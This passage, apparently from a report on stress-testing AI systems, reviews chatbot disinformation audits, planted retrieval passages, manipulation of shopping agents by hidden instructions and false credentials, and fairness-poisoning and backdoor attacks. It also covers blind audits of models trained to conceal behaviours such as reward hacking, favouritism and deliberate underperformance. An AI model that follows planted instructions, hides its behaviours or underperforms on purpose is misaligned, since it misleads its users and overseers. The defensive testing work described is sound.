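Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using some designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. The two studies' figures for how often chatbots linked to Pravda sites are much closer, at 12% and 8%, and counting links takes little judgement. Differences in prompt wording and scoring therefore probably explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%.

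For example, NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", referring to Trump's social network, which Ukraine's president had not banned. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* Zelensky had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), records no links to Pravda in the answers. Wording may not be the only reason for the difference, because by then NewsGuard had published its refutation, which the chatbots could find. A false story is no longer a good test question once it has become famous as one. In an informal retest described by UTS (2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both this story and the one about the effigy.

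Nor do the hostile requests account for all of NewsGuard's figure. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told DW that neutral and leading questions also produced misinformation.

Two studies from 2026 differ even more. The larger is Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), which used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and to collect nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions about Kremlin narratives agreed with those narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

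The other study, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), deliberately tested chatbots on stories where they were likely to do badly. GDI, which tracks disinformation, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about stories that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had hardly covered. Both models repeated the contested claim in about 70% of their 128 answers.

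| Test | Questions | Chatbots or models | Answers that repeated or supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 10 | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13, on broad and narrow claims | 4 | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 6,000, from propaganda and news | 5 | under 10% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Only topics with little mainstream coverage | 2 | 70–71% |

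How answers are scored affects the results as much as the questions do. GDI asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says Russia had not. In one answer, Mistral reported the Russian defence ministry's claim and warned that such claims are sometimes exaggerated. GDI classed this as repeating the claim but flagging it. Alyukov and colleagues would probably have counted it as not supporting the claim. NewsGuard would probably have called it misinformation, because its rules include claims repeated "only with a caveat urging caution".

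The 70% figure therefore doesn't show the large difference between the two models. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in a further 42%, compared with 14% for Mistral. Mistral's answers about Volnoye ranged from "no evidence" to a flat yes over eight attempts, so a tester has to ask each question several times. Counting links isn't enough, because Claude sometimes searched the web without citing what it found.

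The risk to an ordinary user depends on how often people ask about obscure false stories, so none of these percentages measures it. Outsiders can't measure that frequency. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregate data on what users ask.

NewsGuard's regular audits, which cover false news stories of all kinds, still find that chatbots often repeat false claims. In January 2026, 11 chatbots did so more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). But that audit used only ten claims, and results can vary widely between audits. The rate was 20% in *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and 35% a month later, according to *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The choice of claims probably explains more of that jump than changes in the chatbots do.

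A joint test by NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR gave a more favourable result. The questions in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) were based on 30 false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. Huo (2026) reported that the chatbots mostly refuted these narratives. The AI summaries that search engines show above their results did worse, so a company that offers both a chatbot and search summaries should test both.

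The language of the question can matter too. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four open models that shared a common base but had further training for different language communities. When the questions were in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly, so a buyer can't judge a model's resistance by its origin.

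### What organised campaigns have achieved

Some people plant false text as a protest against AI companies. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes their aim as feeding future models enough bad material to make them less useful. One Reddit group started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

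The group's best-known success was a story that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. According to one of the posts, he was bitten by his vice president, who had also died. Few people would have believed this, but for some time users who asked DuckDuckGo got an AI search summary stating that Trump had died of rabies. The summary has apparently since been corrected. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts were clearly satire.

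This shows that coordinated posts can put a false claim in a search summary, but it isn't evidence that the group has damaged a trained model. The false answer appeared soon after the posts and seems to have since disappeared, as expected if it came from live search. To show lasting damage, somebody would have to find the claim in a later model with search switched off.

Other campaigns have far more money. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a *Guardian* report on a fake American think tank with Israeli government funding. In nine days, its website published about a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. An advertising firm built the site and received nearly a million dollars. Like the Pravda network's 3.6 million articles, these figures measure effort rather than effect, and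 the account includes no test of whether any chatbot's answers changed.

### Planting passages in a private store

Testers can plant false stories in a copy of the document store that a company's own chatbot searches, to avoid misleading real users. They can also control how much reliable material the chatbot can find in the copy.

The invented hospital has an assistant that answers staff questions from 20,000 passages of medical guidance. The software turns each passage and each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then picks the five passages closest to the question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. For each of 200 questions about doses, the tester plants a passage giving the wrong dose.

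A false passage can do harm only if the search picks it and the model then follows it:

P(harm) = P(picked) × P(followed, if picked)

If the search picks the false passage for 160 of the 200 questions and the model follows it in 40 of those cases, the rate is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, or 20%. The hospital can reduce the first factor by improving its search or limiting who can add documents. It can reduce the second by having the model point out when passages disagree.

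The tester then varies the number of false passages, with and without the correct one in the store. These results are also invented.

| False passages per question | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose given, correct passage present | 1% | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| Wrong dose given, correct passage removed | 4% | 75% | 80% | 82% |

In this example, one false passage is enough for the attack to succeed when the store doesn't contain the correct passage, and adding more makes little difference. When the correct passage is present, the attacker has to outnumber it with false ones. The same experiment could help settle the argument over the Pravda network for a particular chatbot, because it separates the effect of a data void from that of volume.

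As with fake headlines, the tester needs true cases too, such as a passage announcing a genuine change to a recommended dose.

### Shopping agents and dishonest sellers

When an agent can spend money, a false page may cost its user more than a wrong answer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this. Agents acting for customers search for restaurants or building contractors, question the agents that represent those businesses, and pay for an order. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The customer's gain from a purchase is

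U = V × F − P

V is what the order is worth to the customer, which the team set at twice its average price. F is 1 if the business offers everything the customer asked for and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price paid. If a dish costs $10 on average, V is $20. A customer who wants live music and pays $9 for the dish gains $11 if the restaurant has live music and loses $9 if it doesn't, regardless of any awards the restaurant claims.

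To test manipulation, the team rewrote businesses' descriptions in five ways. Three used ordinary sales tricks: false awards and certificates, invented popularity, and scare stories about competitors. The other two hid text that looked like instructions to the customer's agent, and the stronger of these also invented an emergency. The team then compared the payments each business received with those it received under an honest description.

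| Customer's agent | False credentials, popularity and scare stories | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | Payments rose | Often captured all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Payments rose, especially with false credentials and popularity | Often captured all payments |

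Another small model, Qwen3-14B, paid dishonest businesses very little, but only because it rarely completed a payment to anyone, so a tester who counted only successful attacks would have rated it among the safest models.

A business could also win without lying, by replying first. The agents took the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time, and hardly ever took the third. Testers therefore need to vary the order of replies, or they may attribute sales to persuasion when they resulted from a fast reply.

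People devised Microsoft's attacks, but for *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues had a language model generate roughly 30,000 stranger strategies from 2,500 Wikipedia articles. They tested these in a simplified market with one buyer and one seller. The seller valued its coffee beans at $4 each, so selling for less meant a loss. One buyer claimed that a "Geneva Coffee Convention" limited the price to $2. Against these strategies, Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. GPT-5 never sold at a loss in 1,000 negotiations without them.

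The 0.5% is an average over thousands of strategies, most of which failed, but a dishonest buyer can reuse one that works. Huang and colleagues also describe how *Wall Street Journal* reporters showed fake official documents to an AI agent running a vending machine and got it to give away snacks and accept deals at a loss.

The models in both experiments date from 2025 or earlier. In GDI's test, at least two newer models still repeated planted claims, but they had no money to spend.

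### What the defences cost

A developer can block known bad sources, either before training or during search. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) removed the Pravda network and sites under EU sanctions from its training data. It also filtered Russian-language pages on certain topics, because Russian law suppresses dissenting views on them. As a result, the model is trained on less of what Russians write about those topics.

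GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it, for one. Yet about as many answers agreed with the claim, at 10 and 13 of the 34, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. NewsGuard had predicted this problem in 2025. The Pravda sites copy stories from elsewhere, so blocking them leaves the originals available, and the network keeps adding new addresses.

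NewsGuard reports a better result in *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*. Combining its ratings of news sites with its list of known false claims eliminated false answers about a set of Russian stories. Leading chatbots gave disinformation about a fifth of the time when asked the same questions. NewsGuard sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in the outcome. A list of known false claims also can't include newly invented ones.

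Checking for corroboration could catch a new false story. When GDI asked about Volnoye, Claude warned that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the defence ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. As with trading agents, the sources must be independent, because a network of 150 sites can repeat one invented story. Searching more widely may not help by itself. In Microsoft's market, giving agents 100 search results instead of three reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

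Corroboration also makes a chatbot doubt true stories that only one outlet has covered, such as a local newspaper's report of a factory fire.

The last defence is for a chatbot to refuse to answer when it has few reliable sources. NewsGuard's figures, quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), give a rough idea of the trade-off.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
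| False claim repeated | 18% | 35% |
| No answer | 31% | 0% |
| False claim refuted | 51% | 65% |

When the chatbots stopped refusing, users received more false answers and more correct ones. Fewer refusals explain only part of the rise in false answers, because the false share of answered questions also rose, from 26% (18/69) to 35%. If a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the 2024 chatbots did slightly better, with a net score of 33 points (51 − 18) against 30 (65 − 35) for the later ones. But every question in these audits concerned a false claim. On everyday questions, where most answers would have been right, refusing three in ten would harm users far more.

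## Can a test reveal bias that has been introduced?

Introduced bias here means a change in a system's data or training that makes the system treat one group of people worse, whether an attacker makes the change deliberately or a careless clerk makes it by accident. The system's overall results may hardly change, because the bias harms one group, whereas false text on the web misleads anyone who asks about it. Many systems already treat groups differently before anyone interferes, so a tester needs a baseline, such as a copy of the system trained on clean records.

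### Measuring the gap between groups

Two common measures of fairness compare how often a system gives groups a and b a favourable decision (Ŷ = 1):

Demographic parity gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

Equal opportunity gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

G is a person's group, and Y = 1 means the person merits the favourable decision, for instance because they would repay a loan. Demographic parity compares the groups' approval rates among all applicants, while equal opportunity compares them only among applicants who merit approval. A third measure, disparate impact, divides one group's approval rate by the other's. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, cite a US guideline that this ratio should be at least 0.8.

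Suppose the invented bank receives 10,000 applications, 1,000 of them from a minority group. In both groups, 80% of applicants are creditworthy, and the bank's model approves 78% of creditworthy applicants and 10% of the others. Then somebody alters the training records, and the approval rate among creditworthy minority applicants falls to 60%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy minority applicants approved | 624 of 800 (78%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
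| All minority applicants approved | 644 of 1,000 (64.4%) | 500 of 1,000 (50.0%) |
| All other applicants approved | 5,796 of 9,000 (64.4%) | 5,796 of 9,000 (64.4%) |
| All applicants approved | 6,440 of 10,000 (64.4%) | 6,296 of 10,000 (63.0%) |
| Correct decisions | 8,040 of 10,000 (80.4%) | 7,896 of 10,000 (79.0%) |

The model now rejects 144 more people who would have repaid. The equal opportunity gap has risen from zero to 18 points, the demographic parity gap has risen to 14.4 points, and the disparate impact ratio is 0.78. But because the shock affects only a tenth of the applicants, the overall approval rate and accuracy have each dropped by only 1.4 points, which the bank could easily attribute to a slightly different mix of applicants.

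To calculate the equal opportunity gap, the bank must know which applicants would repay, but it never finds out for those it rejects. False labels in the test data can also hide the gap, because minority borrowers who repaid but are recorded as defaulters are left out of the calculation. Demographic parity doesn't depend on those labels, but it can't distinguish bias from a real difference in how many people in each group would repay. A tester should therefore report both measures, using records with trustworthy labels.

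### Attacks that aim at fairness

Solans and colleagues designed an early attack of this kind. It adjusts poisoned training records in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the disadvantaged group's losses relative to the other group's. They tested it on the records of 6,167 Florida offenders, which researchers use to predict who will be arrested again. The attack made the model less fair but had only a modest effect on accuracy. An ordinary poisoning attack, designed to lower accuracy, affected fairness much less, so a developer who tests only with that kind of attack could miss this weakness.

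The attack also worked when the attacker couldn't see the model and developed the attack on a substitute. But this version became erratic once the poisoned data exceeded about 20%, and it sometimes lowered accuracy enough for a court using the model to notice.

*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) introduced two more methods. The influence attack is slow but lets the attacker choose how much accuracy to give up for more unfairness. The anchoring attack is subtler but doesn't let the attacker control that tradeoff. In one form of anchoring, the attacker picks a person with a good outcome from the disadvantaged group and a person with a bad outcome from the advantaged group. The attacker then reverses both outcomes and adds copies of the altered records to the training data.

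In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) compared anchoring with their own attack, which adds records where advantaged people always get the good outcome and disadvantaged people always get the bad one. They proved that enough of these records will make naive Bayes, a simple type of model, decide by group alone. The table shows their results for logistic regression on the Florida data, with gender as the group. The fairness gap is the larger of the equal opportunity gap and the matching gap among people who don't merit the favourable decision.

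| Attack | Change in accuracy | Change in fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, poison selected to preserve accuracy | −0.3 points | +33.6 points |
| Anchoring, poison selected to maximise unfairness | −13.4 points | +66.5 points |
| Chan and Tong's attack | −28.1 points | +77.0 points |

Chan and Tong's attack did the most harm, but a developer would be unlikely to release a model that had lost 28 points of accuracy. The mildest attack is more worrying because ordinary testing would probably miss it. However, all three attacks added as many poisoned records as clean ones, and few attackers could double a company's data without anyone noticing.

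An attacker can introduce bias against any group, including one that the law doesn't protect. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) made models fail on chosen subsets of ordinary cases. Unlike a backdoor, this attack needs no trigger, so it can harm people in the subset without anyone altering the model's inputs. They also proved that, under some assumptions, no defence can stop such an attack. Some subsets are easier to poison than others, and *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) examines why. A bank that finds its model robust for one group therefore can't assume it is robust for another.

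An attacker can also use a backdoor to make a model unfair. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack in which a trigger widens the demographic parity gap without lowering overall accuracy. Comparing groups on data without the trigger might not reveal the bias.

### When debiasing makes the gap wider

Developers sometimes use debiasing methods to narrow gaps between groups. Zhu and colleagues tested several of these methods with SAVAGE, their tool for finding the most harmful data errors. They altered 10% of the labels in the census data on high earners, choosing the errors to widen the equal opportunity gap.

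| Debiasing method | Equal opportunity gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Reweighing | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Learning Fair Representations | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fair Sampler | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Reweighing more than doubled the gap. It gives some training records more weight so that group and outcome appear unrelated, but it calculates those weights from the recorded labels, so the false labels presumably distorted them. Learning Fair Representations almost eliminated the gap, but its F1 of 0.01 means that the model identified almost none of the high earners. Because the equal opportunity gap is zero when a model approves nobody, a tester who looked only at the gap would have rated Learning Fair Representations the fairest method, even though it produced the least useful model.

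Fair Sampler, a method built to handle wrong labels, did narrow the gap, but its F1 was still only 0.20, compared with at least 0.47 for every method on clean data. When Zhu and colleagues removed records instead of altering labels, Reweighing again widened the gap, from 0.22 to 0.36. Fair Shift, a method for data where the link between group and outcome has changed, narrowed the gap to 0.13 and kept an F1 of 0.35, close to the 0.38 without debiasing. A developer should therefore run the shock test on the whole system, including debiasing, and set a minimum for performance as well as a maximum for the gap.

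### Slant in language models

A language model can treat people differently without making a formal decision about them. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned small models on questions in African American Vernacular English paired with replies based on racial stereotypes. They then asked the models questions in that dialect and in standard American English, and used software to score how toxic the answers were.

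Adding 200 poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones raised the score of a model with 3 billion parameters from 5.30 to 35.07 on the dialect and from 0.80 to 4.47 on standard English. A tester who used only standard English would have missed most of the damage.

The effect didn't change steadily with the number of poisoned examples. With 15,000 clean examples, the same model's score on the dialect was 16.58 after 50 poisoned examples, 1.45 after 100 and 2.43 after 200. Abbas and colleagues suggest complex interactions as the cause, but random differences between training runs could also explain such jumps.

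The toxicity software also missed stereotypes expressed in polite language, so Abbas and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for them. It flagged stereotypes in 32 to 50% of answers from two other models, and the share did not clearly rise as the number of poisoned examples increased from 4 to 200. GPT-4o might also flag many answers from a clean model.

A language model can lean politically without anyone having planted the slant. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, used the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire for voters, to compare the political positions of language models with those of German parties. The models leaned towards left-wing parties, the larger ones more strongly, and their answers changed with the language of the questions. To detect a planted slant, a tester therefore has to compare the same model's answers before and after the suspected change, with the questions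 in the same language.

Someone can also slant a model's output through its prompt, without changing the training data. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and Dietrich (2026) used hostile prompts to make models write slanted summaries of legislative videos. The summaries' average score on a scale of political neutrality rose from 2.14 to 4.56 after the models repeatedly corrected their own work. This large improvement may not carry over to a slant from training, because the model doing the correcting would have the slant too.

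### Comparing groups and comparing pairs

The most direct test compares each group's results from a clean copy of the system with its results from an altered copy. Many banks already compare groups to check that their lending is fair, and O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* suggests that the same analysis could uncover deliberate discrimination. It also recommends using the model to score a company's own employees and contractors, in case one of them has trained it to favour people like themselves.

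Small groups make this comparison noisy. If the bank tests its model on 1,000 applicants, only about 80 will be creditworthy members of the minority, and chance alone will typically move their approval rate by four or five percentage points. The bank would probably notice a fall from 78% to 60%, but not one from 78% to 74%.

A paired test gives the system the same application twice and changes only the applicant's group. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran paired tests on seven language models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. One pair described a 55-year-old janitor who said he earned $156,564 a year and wanted a loan for a motorcycle. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the application as possible fraud when the man was described as Caucasian, but approved it and described his income as strong when he was described as African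 American. Neither explanation gave ethnicity as a reason.

One pair proves little, so Arcuschin and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the two decisions differ. Suppose the bank tests 1,000 pairs and 920 get matching decisions. In 60 pairs the model approves only the majority version, and in 20 only the minority version, so the minority's approval rate is 4 percentage points lower (40/1,000). If group made no difference, the 80 disagreements would split about evenly, like coin tosses. A split as uneven as 60 to 20 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

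Most of the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found were between 2 and 6 points. Of the biases they found that the models' explanations rarely mentioned, all those involving gender favoured women and all those involving race favoured minorities. Existing biases like these could hide an introduced one. If a model starts out favouring minority applicants by 6 points and poisoned data push it 6 points the other way, a test of the poisoned model alone will show no bias.

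Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether their method could find known biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to apply 20 biases in each direction and keep them out of its written reasoning. The method found 34 of the 40 and always identified which side the model favoured. It might do worse on biases from poisoned training data, since the biases in this test came from explicit instructions.

Pairs can also measure preferences in ordinary text. Graf and colleagues did this for the companies that their poison favoured by swapping the two names in an otherwise identical sentence and checking which version the model gave a higher probability. They used 20 test sentences that had not appeared in the poison.

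Changing only the group is surprisingly hard. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model write the pairs, then discarded 42% of the attributes they had planned to test because a quality check found that the pairs differed in other ways too. A paired test can also miss indirect bias. If the bank's model isn't given ethnicity but gives lower scores to applicants from postcodes where the minority lives, changing the stated ethnicity has no effect. Comparing the approval rates of real groups would reveal the gap.

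### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team hides a bias in a finished model and another tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 exercise by Anthropic in which three of four teams found an objective that colleagues had hidden in a model. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, so the exercise is only indirect evidence about finding bias against a group. The paper also cites an exercise in which auditors who could study only the models' inputs and outputs failed to identify models that were underperforming on purpose.

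Four teams are a small sample, and people who know the answer can't repeat the search. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to admit to it. The agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many pieces of text for the model to continue. On the hardest quarter of the models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

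Two of the behaviours resemble introduced bias. In one, the model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. In the other, it gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this favouritism by chatting, because it had no reason to mention Anthropic. A different tool made the model write what a user might say, and the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies. With this tool, it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

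These rates may overstate the agent's ability, since it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. All 56 models also had something to find, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag an untouched one. A company that runs a blind audit should include some untouched models. On the other hand, the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might find more.

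### Which groups should a tester check?

Group comparisons and paired tests require the tester to know which groups to compare. The bank may check for bias by gender and ethnicity but never think to check for bias against people who write informally.

A program by Arcuschin and colleagues can find some biases without being given a list of groups to test. It shows a language model 30 sample applications, asks which features might sway a biased person, and builds pairs of applications to test each suggestion. It found biases that earlier studies had not looked for. Gemma 3 27B's loan approval rate was 4.4 percentage points higher when the application used formal language, and QwQ-32B favored applicants who spoke Spanish for a job that didn't require it. But the program can test only what the language model suggests, so people who know the field should add their own suggestions.

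A longer list also makes small biases harder to confirm. A tester can combine ten yes-or-no attributes into 59,048 groups, many of which will contain hardly anyone. If the tester checks 1,000 groups at the usual 5% level, about 50 will look biased by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues avoid such false alarms by dividing the 5% by the number of attributes tested, but accept that this makes them miss some real biases.

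A shock test can avoid much of this problem, because the tester also has a clean model. The bank can run the same 10,000 applications through the clean and altered models, list the decisions that changed, and look for what those applicants have in common. In the invented case, the list would contain 144 creditworthy people, all from the minority, and the pattern would be obvious even if nobody had thought to check that group. Retraining changes some decisions at random, so the bank should also compare two separately trained clean models to see how many changes to expect. The test won't find a bias that was already in the bank's only set of records, because the "clean" model would have learned it too.

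## How severe should the shock be, and what does a pass prove?

Once testers have chosen a fault to inject and the groups to compare, they still have to decide how large the fault should be, and that decision can settle the result in advance. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports tests of four language models at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell gently through the first four levels. At the fifth, the strongest model dropped to 0.65 and the others to between 0.41 and 0.46. A tester who stopped at level four could have passed all of them. (The fifth level contains questions with an impossible premise, so it is partly a different kind of shock and not just a larger dose.)

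Testers can base severity on past incidents or on what an attacker could afford. They can also work backwards from a failure.

### Past incidents and attackers' budgets

Past incidents are most useful for deciding how severe an accidental shock should be. If the invented hospital's records show that 8% of its oxygen sensors froze in the worst week of the last five years, it might test at 8% and again at 15%. A company with a short history needs other companies' records too. Goel reports in *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* that bankers and regulators at an April 2026 workshop supported sharing incidents more systematically. The model may also be moved to a new setting. *The s-value* (2021), which presents a measure of how easily a shift in the data can overturn a statistical finding, recommends thresholds that depend on the shift expected between settings.

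For fake accounts, a tester could start with 1,140 bots. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) mentions a network of that size that researchers found on X. But that is the size of one network that was caught, and an attacker who needs more accounts can buy them. The Cambridge team tracked what suppliers charge to pass the text-message check for a new account. In the year to July 2025, the price averaged $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. Worldwide, it averaged $0.10 for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp, so $1,000 would buy about 10,000 checks on X or 980 on WhatsApp. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, though, they succeeded 21% of the time with one supplier and over 90% with another.

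An account also costs money after it passes the check. Selvam and colleagues allowed $3 a month per account in their attack on Community Notes, so ten accounts cost $30 a month by their estimate and $1 at the Cambridge price. They assume that costs rise in proportion to the attack's size, which is reasonable for the 5 to 15 votes they studied. A larger attacker might get a bulk discount or have to spend more to avoid detection.

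*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for the cost of rigging Chatbot Arena:

cost = c_detector + ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action

N is the number of actions the attack needs, and m is the number one account can take without arousing suspicion. If each account can safely view 100 contests, an attacker needs 2,060 accounts to make the 206,000 views required to reach first place. If accounts sell for ten cents each, they add $206 to the basic cost of $440, but at the Japanese price they add about $10,000. A limit on each account therefore gives much better protection where accounts are expensive.

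*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) describes how to compute the cheapest way to get a fake website past a detector. The method assigns a cost to each change the attacker could make, then searches for the cheapest series of changes that turns a version the detector blocks into one it allows. Attackers who don't have all the information used in this search may pay more.

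### The smallest shift that causes a failure

That search is a reverse stress test in which the size of the shock is what it costs to produce. Accidental changes in data have no such price, so statisticians measure the size of the change itself.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a system's stability as the smallest shift that pushes its performance past a chosen limit. They argue that engineers usually know what error rate they could not accept, but have little idea how far next year's data will move. Their definition is

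I_y(P) = min KL(Q‖P), over all Q with E_Q[R] ≥ y

P is the distribution of the test cases and Q is a shifted version of it. R is the loss on a case, for example 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and y is the failure level. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from P and is zero when the two are the same.

Imagine a card company whose fraud model misjudges 500 of 10,000 payments, or 5%. The company considers 10% a failure. The smallest shift that gets there doubles the weight of every misjudged payment and cuts the weight of every other payment by about 5%. The 500 errors then count as 1,000 and the 9,500 correct decisions as 9,000. The divergence is

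0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.021 nats

A nat is a unit of information, like a bit but with natural logarithms. If the error rate has risen from 5% to 10%, each payment the company checks adds on average 0.021 nats of evidence for the higher rate. Odds of 20 to 1 need about 3 nats (ln 20), or roughly 145 checked payments, so the shift could go unnoticed for a while. But chance alone would rarely produce so many errors in a large batch. If the true rate were still 5%, fewer than one in 30,000 batches of 500 payments would show 10% errors.

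However, every model with a 5% error rate gets the same 0.021, so the figure alone can't be used to tell this model from the others. They all get the same figure because the calculation allows errors to become more common without any reason. A useful test allows only shifts that somebody could describe, such as a change in the share of payments made online. Suppose that share is now 20%.

| | Model A | Model B |
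|---|---|---|
| Error on online payments | 21% | 9% |
| Error on payments in shops | 1% | 4% |
| Error overall | 5% | 5% |
| Online share at which error reaches 10% | 45% | None |
| Divergence | 0.16 nats | None is enough |

Managers can discuss whether online payments might rise from 20% to 45%, perhaps after a merger with an online shop, but they can't usefully discuss the same shift expressed as 0.16 nats. Namkoong and colleagues' definition lets testers describe the shift in percentages, because R can be the average error for each kind of case instead of the error on each individual case.

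The method only reweights cases already in the data, so it can't represent a new camera or a kind of fraud nobody has recorded. Namkoong and colleagues also proved that severe failure levels are harder to estimate, because the result then depends on a few extreme cases.

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, let the search alter records as well as reweight them. In one version, the cost for each record is

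θ₁ × w × d + θ₂ × (w ln w − w + 1)

Here d is the squared distance the record moves and w is its new weight, which starts at 1. If the tester makes θ₁ infinite, the search can only reweight records, and the average cost is θ₂ times the divergence above. If θ₂ is infinite, the search can only alter records. The search treats the recorded labels as correct, so it doesn't cover wrong ones.

The penalties for altering and for reweighting records affect which model looks safest. Blanchet and colleagues compared three small neural networks that predict Californians' incomes. One was trained in the ordinary way, one on altered records, and one with extra emphasis on its worst cases. The last two were both more stable than the first. The network trained on altered records did best when the penalty for altering was low, and the one that emphasised its worst cases did best when the penalty for reweighting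 was low. The team saw a similar pattern in data on health insurance and on Brazilian COVID patients.

They also ran the search letting only one column of the income data change. The column that marks a person as American Indian was among the most sensitive. The network's accuracy was 82% overall but only 72% for the racial group where it was lowest. Training the network against changes in the American Indian column alone raised accuracy for that group more than training it against changes in all the racial columns did.

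In *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, Monteiro and Loubes (2026) choose a shift, such as a higher debt-to-income ratio or an older population, and compute the smallest change to the records that produces it. In the simplest case, every record changes by the same amount, so raising the average age by five years makes everyone five years older and leaves their other details unchanged. This is easy to describe but not always realistic, because people's incomes change as they age. The method also measures only how the predictions change, not whether they are correct, because the altered records don't belong to real people whose outcomes could be checked.

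An experiment with real scanners shows more clearly how much realism matters. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model to redraw a patient's chest X-ray as if another manufacturer's scanner had taken it. They then compared the change in a pneumonia detector's performance on the redrawn images with the change on real images from that scanner. The correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best of five simple distortions, such as blur or extra contrast. These figures come from only 18 comparisons, which were not fully independent, and the correlation for mammograms was lower, at 0.69. The generative model also needed images from the new scanner, though not their diagnoses, so the method can't simulate a scanner that nobody has used yet.

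### Should testers combine shocks?

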